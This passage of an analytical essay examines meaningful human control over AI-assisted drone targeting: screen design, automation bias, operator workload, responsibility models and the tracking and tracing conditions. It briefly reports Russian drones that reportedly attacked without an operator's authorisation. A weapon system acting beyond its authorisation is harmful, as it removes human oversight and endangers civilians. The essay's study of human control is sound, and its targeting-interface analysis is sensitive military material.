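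Over all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference. Participants chose correctly 57 per cent of the time with them and 56 per cent without. Since participants using the forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, with an implied accuracy of about 67 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw the suggestion at once. For an army, the equivalent would be operators wrongly refusing a few lawful targets.

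The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, which matters for drones because a 30-second wait delays the operator far more than an extra click. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Participants tended to handle the AI's mistakes worst when using the designs they liked and trusted most. If Ukrainian units choose modules partly by how pleasant they are to use, they may favour screens on which operators miss more of the AI's errors.

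Radiologists have also tried judging mammograms before seeing any marks on them. In a study by Zheng and colleagues that Kneusel and Mozer describe, radiologists missed more of the unmarked tumours when the marks appeared together with the image. Showing the marks after the radiologist's first reading avoided this harm, but the marks then did not help much.

People who make their own judgement before seeing a machine's answer still often defer to it. In the robot experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, everyone answered before the robot did, and most changed their identification when it disagreed. Judging first may work better when people are sure of their first answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in the first answer cut the odds of adopting conflicting AI advice by about 42 per cent. But a confident person can be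 wrong. After seeing the AI's answers, participants were right only 49.8 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. They would have been right more often if they had always adopted its answer.

The size of Buçinca and colleagues' effect is also hard to generalize to soldiers, because their participants were lay people doing a short online task for $2.50. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no such evidence in four, all of which had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work. Trained crews may therefore follow fewer wrong suggestions to begin with, which would leave less for a forcing design to correct.

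On a drone, the operator could press a key for "military", "civilian" or "unsure" before the software shows him any boxes. This needn't delay the attack if the detector recognises vehicles only from close up, because by then he is already watching them. But it would not help with objects he notices only because of a box.

### Confirming, refusing and marking freely

A designer who wants to prevent accidental attacks can make the operator hold the button for a second or press it twice. This protects against slips, such as a thumb landing on the button when the operator's vehicle hits a bump. It is less likely to correct a misjudgement, since an operator who mistakes a lorry for an army truck can still hold the button or press it twice. After a few dozen attacks, an operator would probably make the two presses in one movement.

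The second step could be more useful if it required a decision. Buçinca and colleagues mention other forcing functions, including checklists and asking people to rule out an alternative explicitly. After choosing a truck, the operator might have to press a different key to record that he has looked for a red cross. He could press that key by habit too, so its position or the question might have to change occasionally. Each question would add a second or two.

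Refusing a box should be as easy as accepting it. If the operator can accept a box with his thumb but has to open a menu to refuse it, the controls favour attack, especially when he is unsure. But equal ease is not enough by itself. Matzen and colleagues gave participants equally easy buttons for "target present" and "target absent", and the participants still missed more wrong boxes when the software was nearly always right.

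If the software immediately puts the box back on a lorry the operator has rejected, he may accept it the third time it appears just to clear the screen. A good reject key would suppress that box for the rest of the flight and let him restore it if he changes his mind.

A free cursor lets the operator act on a target he finds himself, as Kneusel and Mozer's participants could, but he still needs time to find it. In *Satisfaction of search*, people searched natural scenes for hidden faces and clicked on each one they found. They took about three seconds to find a conspicuous face and more than seven to find an inconspicuous one. With five seconds left, an operator might see a truck in the open and place his cursor on it, but he would probably not find one under the trees.

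### The case for speed, and for slowing down earlier

Makers have a strong argument against slower controls, because any delay gives the link more time to fail before the operator has locked on. If the link has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each second of the approach, a check that adds four seconds would make about 19 per cent of attacks fail. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait would be impractical, because the drone would cover a kilometre in that time. A failed attack can also lead to casualties if the truck that escapes is carrying shells to a gun.

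Much of the checking can happen before the final approach, while the link is still good. A crew can study reconnaissance video before take-off, agree on which vehicle to target, and record why they think it is military. On the final approach, the operator then only has to check that the box is on the same vehicle and that nothing important has changed, which might take a second.

Deciding earlier also means deciding with less visual detail, and the scene can change afterward, for instance if the soldiers from the truck raise their hands. An early decision therefore can't replace the last look. A crew searching a road for whatever turns up may have no earlier chance to judge the target. The pilot could fly past once before attacking, but this would use battery and give the enemy time to shoot at the drone.

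A countdown could help the operator decide whether he has time for another look, but it could also push him to click because he is about to lose the drone. What happens at zero matters more than the countdown display. If the operator hesitates, there is no attack when the proposal simply expires, but there is one when the drone is set to attack at zero unless he has pressed "cancel". The US directive would count a weapon with that second setting as autonomous.

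### One scene on two screens

Suppose a drone approaches a road with a delivery lorry, an army truck and a gun under a camouflage net. Its detector scores the lorry at 0.88, the truck at 0.81 and the gun at 0.30, and the detection threshold is 0.5.

On the first screen, the operator sees one red box around the lorry, labelled "target" and already selected. He can only accept the box, which starts the attack with one press, or refuse it. On the second screen, he sees grey boxes around the lorry and the truck, both labelled "vehicle" and neither selected. He has an attack key, an equally convenient reject key and a cursor he can put anywhere. Either screen could probably satisfy the US directive's interface rules if it made clear what the drone would do next.

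| Operator's error | Single preselected box | Neutral boxes, reject key and free cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the lorry because of its box | Easier, with one press | Harder, because he has to point at it and can compare it with the truck |
| Overlooks the army truck | Easier, because it has no box | Harder |
| Overlooks the gun | Easy | Still easy, unless he has time to search |
| Attacks a farm building | Not possible without a box | Possible with the free cursor |
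| Clicks on the neighbouring vehicle by mistake | Not possible | Possible if the boxes are close together |
| Decides too late | Less likely | More likely |

To illustrate how the errors trade off, suppose the highest-scoring object is an army truck in 900 of 1,000 flights and a civilian lorry with an army truck beside it in the other 100. With the first screen, operators accept every truck and 60 of the 100 lorries. With the second, operators who decide in time accept a quarter of the lorries and attack the adjacent truck in the other cases. If the extra seconds of checking come at the end of the flight, 20 per cent of the drones lose their link before the operator decides. If the operator does most of the checking earlier, 5 per cent do.

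| | Army trucks attacked | Lorries attacked | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single preselected box | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| Neutral boxes, checking at the end | 780 | 20 | 200 |
| Neutral boxes, most checking done earlier | 926 | 24 | 50 |

With late checking, the second screen prevents attacks on 40 lorries but also prevents 120 attacks on army trucks, or three for every lorry spared. With earlier checking, it leads to fewer attacks on lorries and more on army trucks than the first screen does.

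A better detector gives commanders a stronger military reason to choose the fast screen over the slower one, even though operators are most likely to accept the remaining errors on the fast screen. If a lorry scores highest in only ten of the 1,000 flights, late checking spares four lorries but loses 192 attacks on trucks, or 48 for each lorry spared. With earlier checking, the army would still lose about 12 attacks for each lorry spared.

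## What the operator's job becomes and how much of the decision remains theirs

On either of these screens, the operator spends the last seconds of the flight checking the boxes the software has drawn, while the pilot of an ordinary FPV drone has to search the picture, recognise what is in it and hold the drone on course. Handing that work to software changes which skills an army has to teach, how many drones one person can handle and how much that person's decisions affect what the drones attack.

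### From flying to checking

Steering is the first task the operator gives up. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a November 2024 Reuters report published by The Christian Science Monitor, describes software from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics that guides a drone to a target the operator has marked. The company had sold more than 15,000 units by then. Pilots who use the software no longer steer during the final approach, but they still have to find and recognise the target. Adding a detector also automates the search and part of the recognition.

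New pilots probably gain the most from terminal guidance. In 2024 they hit targets far less often than most units, which suggests steering under jamming takes a lot of practice. If the software steers equally well for everybody, armies should be able to train pilots faster, though there appear to be no published figures on how much faster.

Operators still need to learn to fly. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target, and that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Ranges have grown since, but someone still has to get the drone close enough for the software to mark targets, often by hand and through jamming.

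The software also creates new work because, as the institute points out, people have to adapt and retrain it for unfamiliar surroundings. If Russian crews start hanging nets over their trucks, somebody on the Ukrainian side has to notice that the detector is missing the trucks and collect pictures for retraining, which requires being able to recognise a truck without a box drawn around it.

### Relief and lost practice

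A good detector makes looking easier. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes with an automated aid. They processed information more efficiently when its cue was right than when it was wrong, and in one experiment the aid helped most on hard tasks. That advantage was less apparent in another experiment, which mixed reliable, unreliable and unaided trials at random. A detector may therefore help most when the operator knows how far to trust it.

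Automation frees some of the operator's attention, but he might not use it for judgment. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on decades of research on cockpits and control rooms, which found that free time does not necessarily lead people to think about more important decisions. Pilots' awareness of their situation generally falls as automation increases. This may be less true during the final approach, when the operator has good reason to watch the screen, than during an hour of searching an empty road.

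Elish also describes what can happen when people have to take back a task they seldom practise. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and control passed from the autopilot to the pilots. The aircraft began to stall. Lowering the nose corrects a stall, but one of the two junior pilots pulled it up. Both had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Lack of practice was only part of the cause. At extreme angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back each time a pilot began to correct the mistake.

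Recognition is the skill a drone operator is most at risk of losing. To reject a box that the detector has drawn around a delivery lorry, he has to be able to tell it from an army truck in poor video. People learn to do this by looking at many pictures, deciding what each one shows and finding out whether they were right. An operator with a detector sees its label before he has decided for himself, and he may never find out whether the label was correct. NORDA's chief operating officer told Reuters that jamming around valuable targets often made it hard to confirm strikes visually. An operator who confirms 200 boxes without learning which ones were wrong gets very little practice at recognising targets.

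Experienced pilots who start using a detector can already identify vehicles on their own, but recruits who have only worked with the detector's boxes lack that skill. These recruits are also the people whose training armies would most like to shorten. A unit could cut their flying hours and still have them classify vehicles in hundreds of video clips without boxes, where the correct answers are known.

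### One operator with several drones

Once drones can steer themselves, militaries may want to give one operator several of them. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War described a Ukrainian carrier drone that takes two FPVs up to 300 kilometres, and Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six. Both sides were still testing these systems, and the Russian drones reportedly attacked without an operator's authorisation. No operator appears to have publicly described what it is like to confirm targets for several attack drones at once.

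Part of the difficulty is that several boxes can need checking at once. Suppose that each drone presents one box, at a random moment within the same two minutes, and that each box needs 20 seconds of the operator's full attention. With two drones, there is a 31 per cent chance that the second box appears before he has finished with the first. The chance of at least one overlap rises to 70 per cent with three drones and 94 per cent with four. Four boxes take only 80 seconds of work, so his average workload looks reasonable, but he will almost always have to rush a check or make a drone wait. A fixed-wing drone might be able to circle while it waits, but an FPV drone with a fading link can't. Commanders could space out the launches, which would help if the targets appeared when expected.

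Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, also questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Speaking before a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026, she gave her expert opinion rather than a measured result, saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

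The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers some of the experiments in which one person manages several uncrewed vehicles and judges a program's proposals. But those proposals concerned things like which vehicle to send and how best to defend a base, so the experiments don't show whether a busy operator would notice a civilian lorry in a box.

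### How Douer and Meyer measure the operator's share

An operator can be formally in charge of a decision and have almost no influence on it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, which is the duties assigned to a person, from causal responsibility, which is how much the person's actions contribute to what happens. The model quantifies causal responsibility, and the paper uses a weapon that proposes targets as its example.

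The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit because heads and tails are equally likely. An event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. An event that happens 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because a guess that it will happen is nearly always right.

The calculation requires a record of many objects. For each object, let Y be the machine's classification ("target" or "not a target") and Z the outcome (attack or no attack).

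1. Work out H(Z), the uncertainty about whether the weapon attacks an object, for somebody who knows only how often attacks happen.
2. Work out H(Z|Y), the average uncertainty that remains once that person also knows how the machine classified the object.
3. Divide the remaining uncertainty by the total:

Share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share is 0 if the machine's classification is enough to predict every attack, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the classification is no help in predicting attacks.

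In its general form, the model takes into account everything the machine has measured and calculated, including any scores. This matters when the operator's screen shows the scores. Suppose an operator accepts every box that scores above 0.7 and refuses the rest. He seems to be deciding for himself if you know only where the boxes were, but his choices are completely predictable once you also know the scores, so his share of the decision is 0.

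Douer and Meyer then calculate the share for an ideally rational operator who knows how good the machine is. They describe the ability of the operator and the machine by sensitivity, the distance between average readings for targets and for non-targets, measured in standard deviations. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and both weigh the possible errors alike, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, and overruling the machine more often would make his decisions worse.

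The operator's share of the decision rises if he and the machine's designers disagree about which errors are worse. If the machine is three times as sensitive as he is, his share is under 10 per cent when their decision criteria are similar and 40 to 50 per cent when the criteria differ more than tenfold. The criteria could differ this much if the operator dreads hitting civilians and somebody has set a very lenient detection threshold, because he then has to sort the proposed targets by eye.

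The calculation assumes that the operator and the machine observe different things, such as an optical picture and a radar signature. With a drone, both usually work from the same video. If the detector interprets it better than the operator does, the operator's own viewing adds less information, and their share of the decision is probably even smaller than calculated.

The model also gives the operator the same share of the decision with a "confirm" button as with a "cancel" button, because the operator makes the final choice either way. The US directive puts the two in different classes, but the model leaves out time, so it doesn't account for what the drone does if the operator responds too slowly.

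### The share for an operator who can only accept or refuse

Suppose that a detector draws boxes around half of all objects, and that the operator can attack only those. (In Douer and Meyer's example, he may also attack objects that the machine has rejected.) Let a be the proportion of boxes he accepts, so that the drones attack a/2 of all objects. For an event with probability p, the entropy is

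h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Nobody needs to wonder about objects without a box, because the drones never attack them. All the remaining uncertainty concerns the boxed half, so

Share = ½ h(a) / h(a/2).

| Boxes the operator accepts | Total uncertainty, in bits | Uncertainty left once the boxes are known | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
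| 60% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 20%, at random | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

A free cursor would increase his share. If he attacked 95 per cent of the boxed objects and 5 per cent of the unboxed ones, his share would rise from 0.14 to 0.29.

The coin toss shows the limit of the measure, because an operator who never looks at the screen gets a higher share than one who studies every box and accepts 60 per cent of them. The figure measures how independent the attacks are of the machine's output, and a careless operator can achieve that independence as easily as a careful one.

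Like the acceptance rate, the share can also be the same for a good operator and a bad one. Suppose five of every 100 boxes are on civilian lorries and the rest are on army trucks. One operator refuses exactly those five. Another refuses five at random, so attacks nearly all the lorries. Both accept 95 per cent of the boxes, and both have a share of 0.14. An army that required a share of 0.55 as proof of human control would need its operators to refuse about 40 of every 100 boxes, including at least 35 on army trucks.

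The 0.14 figure also does not mean that the operator bears 14 per cent of the responsibility for a particular attack, since it is an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with an earlier model for single events, which scores a person 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made a difference. For the operator of a click-to-confirm drone, N is 0, because the attack already depends on the click. An operator who accepts every box therefore scores 1 on that model, but 0 on Douer and Meyer's, because his decisions add nothing to the machine's. The armourer who fitted the warhead would also score 1 on the earlier model, so it does little to single out the operator.

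### What people did with a better or worse machine

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their calculations on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw rectangles of different heights and decided which came from a taller, "defective" batch. A red or green light showed an automated aid's classification. Students lost two points for passing a defective item and one for rejecting a sound item, and they saw after each decision whether they had been right.

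Douer and Meyer made the task hard for half of the students by giving the two batches more similar heights. Every student worked with a strong aid and a weak aid. The strong aid flagged 87 per cent of defective items and 13 per cent of sound ones, while the weak aid flagged 69 per cent of defective items and 31 per cent of sound ones. In a further experiment, 30 students did the hard task with the strong aid and with an equally sensitive but far more lenient one, which flagged almost every defective item and 65 per cent of the sound ones.

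| Student's task | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Hard (further experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Hard (further experiment) | Strong but lenient | 73% | 85% |

The calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, but this is based on only six group averages and mostly shows that the model ranked the groups in roughly the right order. The model was off by more than 30 percentage points for students who had a hard task and a strong aid, the case that most resembles an operator with a blurred picture and a good detector.

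These students kept more of the decision for themselves than they should have. In the first experiment, they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. On average, participants in a face-matching study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, were also less accurate than the software alone, although its help made them more accurate than they were without it. Those who trusted the software gained more from its help, but also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes.

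The students' stubbornness is surprising, given how readily the radiologists and the robot's human partners in Holbrook and colleagues' study accepted wrong advice. The students may have been more stubborn because they saw pictures while deciding and learned the result of every decision, while the robot's partners did neither. The radiologists also had pictures, however, so this can't be the whole explanation. Drone operators could defer to the machine too much or too little.

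The students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the six groups, their ratings followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Further analysis suggested the ratings depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on what they had done. An operator who keeps hearing that his detector is excellent might therefore feel less responsible for the attacks, even if he uses it in the same way.

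Students saw that the human mattered less, but they still tended to agree that a person using the aid remained responsible for the results. In the first experiment, their average answer on a seven-point scale was 5.9 for the weak aid. For the strong aid, it was 5.0 among students with the easy task and 4.3 among those with the hard task.

### The operator as crumple zone

When people expect more of an operator than he can control, he may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

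Her main example besides Flight 447 is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they were working with misleading instruments in a plant whose managers had ignored recurring faults.

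The same could happen after a drone hits an ambulance. The detector would have found a van, as its makers had trained it to, and the tracker would have stayed locked on it. The only human act in the log would be the operator's click, recorded with a name and a time.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had traced the fault to its software before the story became public. Her cases illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is.

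Experiments give her some support. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. According to a summary by PAVE, a public education campaign about automated vehicles, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

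Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found no such bias against humans in three studies, which had 628 participants and included military scenarios. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine, and blaming one reduced the blame for the other. For drones, blame would then depend largely on the rules. If an army orders operators to check every box the detector draws but gives them three seconds to do it, an operator who clicks on an ambulance has broken a norm, and people may blame the detector less as a result.

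*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues automation in 28 air defence systems and examines well-known failures. It finds that crews have ended up with "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex roles" (quoted on the University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050*). Crew members may have little to do except approve or stop an engagement, but to do that well they need to understand how the system reached its conclusion and what is happening in the sky, and they need time to think about both. Often they have neither the understanding nor the time. Bode and Watts conclude that, under some conditions, automation has already made human control over specific decisions to use force essentially meaningless.

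Bode and Watts also think the role of air defence crews shrank gradually. Bode explains that, over decades, each new automated function reduced what crews decided, and armed forces came to accept the reduced role as human control. Confirmation screens on attack drones could set a similar precedent. But Bode and Watts's argument relies on notorious failures, which are a poor guide to routine operations. Their evidence also comes from air defence, where crews have to react to whatever is flying at them, whereas the side that sends an attack drone can usually choose when to attack, or call the attack off at little risk to itself.

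### Whether the power to refuse keeps the operator responsible

An operator who could have rejected a target proposed by the detector can't simply blame the detector. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that people who use such machines should answer for the result because they set the goals and supervise the work, even if the machine does most of it.

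A low share on Douer and Meyer's measure doesn't excuse the operator either. By that measure, a pharmacist who fills 999 of 1,000 prescriptions as written adds very little to the doctors' decisions. But her job is to catch the one that would kill somebody, and if she lets it through unread, nobody will accept her small average contribution as an excuse. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that judgments of responsibility also depend on a person's authority and duties, what they could foresee and whether they had a chance to prevent the error.

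Douer and Meyer worry that calling operators responsible for what the machine did, when they had little chance to prevent it, could expose them to unjustified legal liability and lead them to blame themselves for the deaths. Similarly, a pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose because she can read the prescription, has trained for years and can ring the doctor. If she lacked that training and had to serve four counters at once, she could still refuse any prescription but would no longer be able to tell which ones were dangerous.

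A recruit who has learned only to confirm boxes is in much the same position. He can reject a box and may even have ten seconds to decide, but he can't tell the lorry from the army truck. He could reject every box he is unsure about, and he deserves some blame if he confirms a vehicle he knows he can't identify. But if he is honest about his uncertainty, he will reject most boxes, and his unit will probably replace him with somebody who doesn't. Much of the responsibility then lies with whoever gave him the job.

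## The tracking and tracing conditions applied to a confirming click

A recruit who can refuse any target the machine proposes but can't tell an army truck from a civilian one has very little control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out what else control requires, and has become the standard philosophical account. It starts from a theory of when people are responsible for ordinary actions that involve no machine.

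### Guidance control and the two conditions

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires the process that leads to the action, which they call its mechanism, to respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason not to act and hold back. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know that he ought to help a stranger in the street and still find it almost impossible to go out. He recognises the reason, but his mechanism barely responds to it, which excuses him.

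The mechanism also has to be the person's own. He must see that his decisions affect the world and that others may judge him for the effects, and he must have good evidence for both views. A brainwashed person fails this requirement, but someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin still meets it, because he chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result. Likewise, an operator who decides in advance to click on every box can't blame the detector for the result.

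Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act. From Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

1. Tracking: the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software and hardware lies between a person and the final effect. It must also respond to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
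2. Tracing: at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge him for those effects.

On this account, including a human step in the process is not enough to give a person control. The person may influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more. They may also lack information or misunderstand what the machine can do.

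Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can control an effect from far away and well in advance, so they disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons, who want a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. But they thought that the robots of 2018 could not respond to the reasons that the law of war requires, so one that started attacks unsupervised on a modern battlefield would fail the tracking condition. A drone may therefore need a click in practice, but only because the person clicking can notice and respond to things the software can't.

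### A strike on a truck that carries wounded soldiers

Suppose a detector puts a box around an army truck that has carried shells all week but today is taking wounded soldiers to hospital. The system meets the tracking condition here only if the presence of the wounded would change the strike. That change could come from the operator, the detector, the screen or the drone, since all of them are part of the system.

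*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with robot swarms, divides tracking into two parts. World-tracking means representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task, and reason-tracking means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible.

If the truck has an open back and the stretchers are plainly visible, a careful operator refuses the box. The system then tracks both the fact and the reason, even though the detector still labels the object "truck". If the operator clicks by reflex, the stretchers appear in the video but don't affect the strike. The equipment is the same in both cases, so whether the attack is under meaningful control depends on the operator's attention, which in turn depends on his training, workload and screen design.

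Now suppose the only sign is a red cross one metre wide on a closed canvas cover. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the cross is less than one pixel wide at 800 metres and about four pixels wide at 150 metres. The careful operator would probably click too if he had to decide early. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that effective tracking requires a system to perceive its surroundings accurately, and here neither the software nor the operator can do so.

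A commander could still protect the wounded by forbidding attacks on trucks whose load the crew can't see, though this would also spare many trucks carrying shells. Whether a strike goes ahead would then depend on the operator's doubt, not on the presence of the wounded, but doubt about what a truck is carrying is also a moral reason not to attack it.

The commander could also keep drones away from roads that ambulances use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution. They suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope safely with cyclists could remain under control if it had its own lane.

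In the last version, the sign appears after the click. A reconnaissance drone's video shows the operator that people are lifting stretchers out of the truck. He would now call off the attack, but he has lost the link to the attacking drone, which keeps following the truck. At 120 kilometres an hour, the drone reaches the truck 12 seconds after lock-on from 400 metres, or a minute after lock-on from 2,000.

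Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness. A few seconds without responsiveness may be acceptable on an empty road, but a minute is harder to defend near a field hospital, where much can change in that time.

The makers could train the software to break off an attack when it detects a red cross, but it might learn to rely on the background of the training images instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in most of the wolf pictures. Software trained on ambulances parked on tarmac might similarly fail to recognise one in a muddy field.

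| Sign of the wounded | Careful operator | Operator who clicks by reflex |
|---|---|---|
| Visible before the click | No strike | Strike |
| Too small in the video | Strike, unless a rule forbids attacks on unseen loads | Strike |
| Appears after the click, with the link gone | Strike, unless the software breaks off | Strike, unless the software breaks off |

In the last case, the careful operator still selected the truck, although the strike later stopped responding to the facts. A strike can also respond to the facts when the operator is careless. If the interface only lets the operator choose objects the detector has boxed, and the detector never boxes ambulances, then ambulances are safe even from an operator who accepts every box.

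### Who has to understand the system

Philosophers use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. He may have been too drunk to control the car, but his responsibility comes from his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases involving several people and a machine.

Suppose the drone hits the truck with the tiny red cross. The operator knows that others will judge him for it. He may not know that the cross disappears at long range, or that the detector puts ambulances in the same class as army trucks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such users to an airline pilot, who has to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty. The pilot relies on engineers and inspectors for much of this check, and they have a duty to make it possible. If the maker of a detector won't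 disclose how often it is wrong, the operator can't check it properly, and part of the responsibility moves back to the maker.

The engineer who chose the classes knows why the software doesn't separate ambulances from other trucks, but he may regard the choice of targets as the army's business and not expect anyone to judge him for it. The commander accepts that he will answer for the attack, but he may overestimate the detector.

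The tracing condition isn't met, even though the engineer and the commander together have all the understanding it calls for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss almost the same case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who don't know them. They conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because one person has to have both kinds of understanding at the same time.

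The tracing condition can be met even though no single officer understands everything about a modern weapon. The knowledge can start out spread over several people, as long as enough of it reaches somebody who accepts responsibility. A commander needs to know how often the detector's boxes are wrong on the kind of road he is sending drones to, how close a drone must be before a red cross is visible, and whether the crew can call the drone back. He doesn't need to know how the engineer built the detector, and an engineer could fit what he does need on a page.

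Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it will be used, how much supervision the mission needs, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may be unable to assess all this, even if official procedures require it.

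A change to the detection threshold can make the commander's understanding of the system outdated. The technician who sets it might switch to a more lenient threshold the evening before a mission so that crews miss fewer targets. In the earlier example, this raised the share of wrong boxes from about one in five to one in two, but the commander would still be relying on the old figure. The technician knows about the change but may see it as routine maintenance. If he had to report it to the commander, one person would again have both kinds of understanding.

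The person who picks the target may also bear little of the responsibility. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, a captain offers a traveller named Jim a choice between shooting one prisoner himself and letting the captain's men shoot them all. In the version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Frances Kamm, Jim has to select the prisoner who will die, but the responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. An officer who gives an operator one second to decide also created the choice, though he isn't a murderer like the captain.

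### Which reasons the strike must respond to

Suppose the operator clicked because he believed the truck was carrying shells and wanted to stop them from reaching a gun. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls a belief and desire of this kind a motivating reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the truck being full of wounded soldiers. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous between these two kinds of reason.

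This strike meets the tracking condition if the drone only has to track motivating reasons, because it did what the operator wanted given what he believed, but it fails if the drone has to track normative reasons. Veluwenkamp finds that later work on the account mostly adopted something close to the first reading, often by referring to intentions and plans. He defends the second reading by returning to guidance control. A drug addict has motivating reasons for taking another dose, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

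This is convincing for drones. A click conveys the operator's intention almost by definition, so nearly every click-to-confirm drone that hits the chosen object would satisfy the first reading.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points to a related problem. A system can respond perfectly to proximal reasons, those closest to the action, and still fail to respond to distal ones. Here the drone fulfils the operator's proximal intention to hit this truck but defeats the commander's distal plan to cut off ammunition without harming the wounded.

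Veluwenkamp also questions whether tracking helps decide who is responsible. Some supporters of the account say that the people whose reasons a system tracks control it and are responsible for what it does. But on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. The wounded soldiers are a reason against the strike for the operator, the commander and the engineer alike, so knowing that a system tracks this reason doesn't show which of them is responsible.

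He sees three ways for supporters to avoid this problem. They could deny that moral reasons are the same for everybody, which would commit them to a disputed moral theory. They could return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people, but would then lose the support of theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could let the tracing condition alone decide who is responsible, the option he finds most plausible.

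The last option also helps with a case in the original account, in which a commander knows that his weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that he meets both conditions, because the weapon responds to his own bad reasons. If tracking concerns good reasons, the weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, but the commander is still to blame because he understood both the weapon and his responsibility for it.

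### Four design properties

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translated the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. They consider each one necessary, but a system with all four might still not be fully under meaningful human control.

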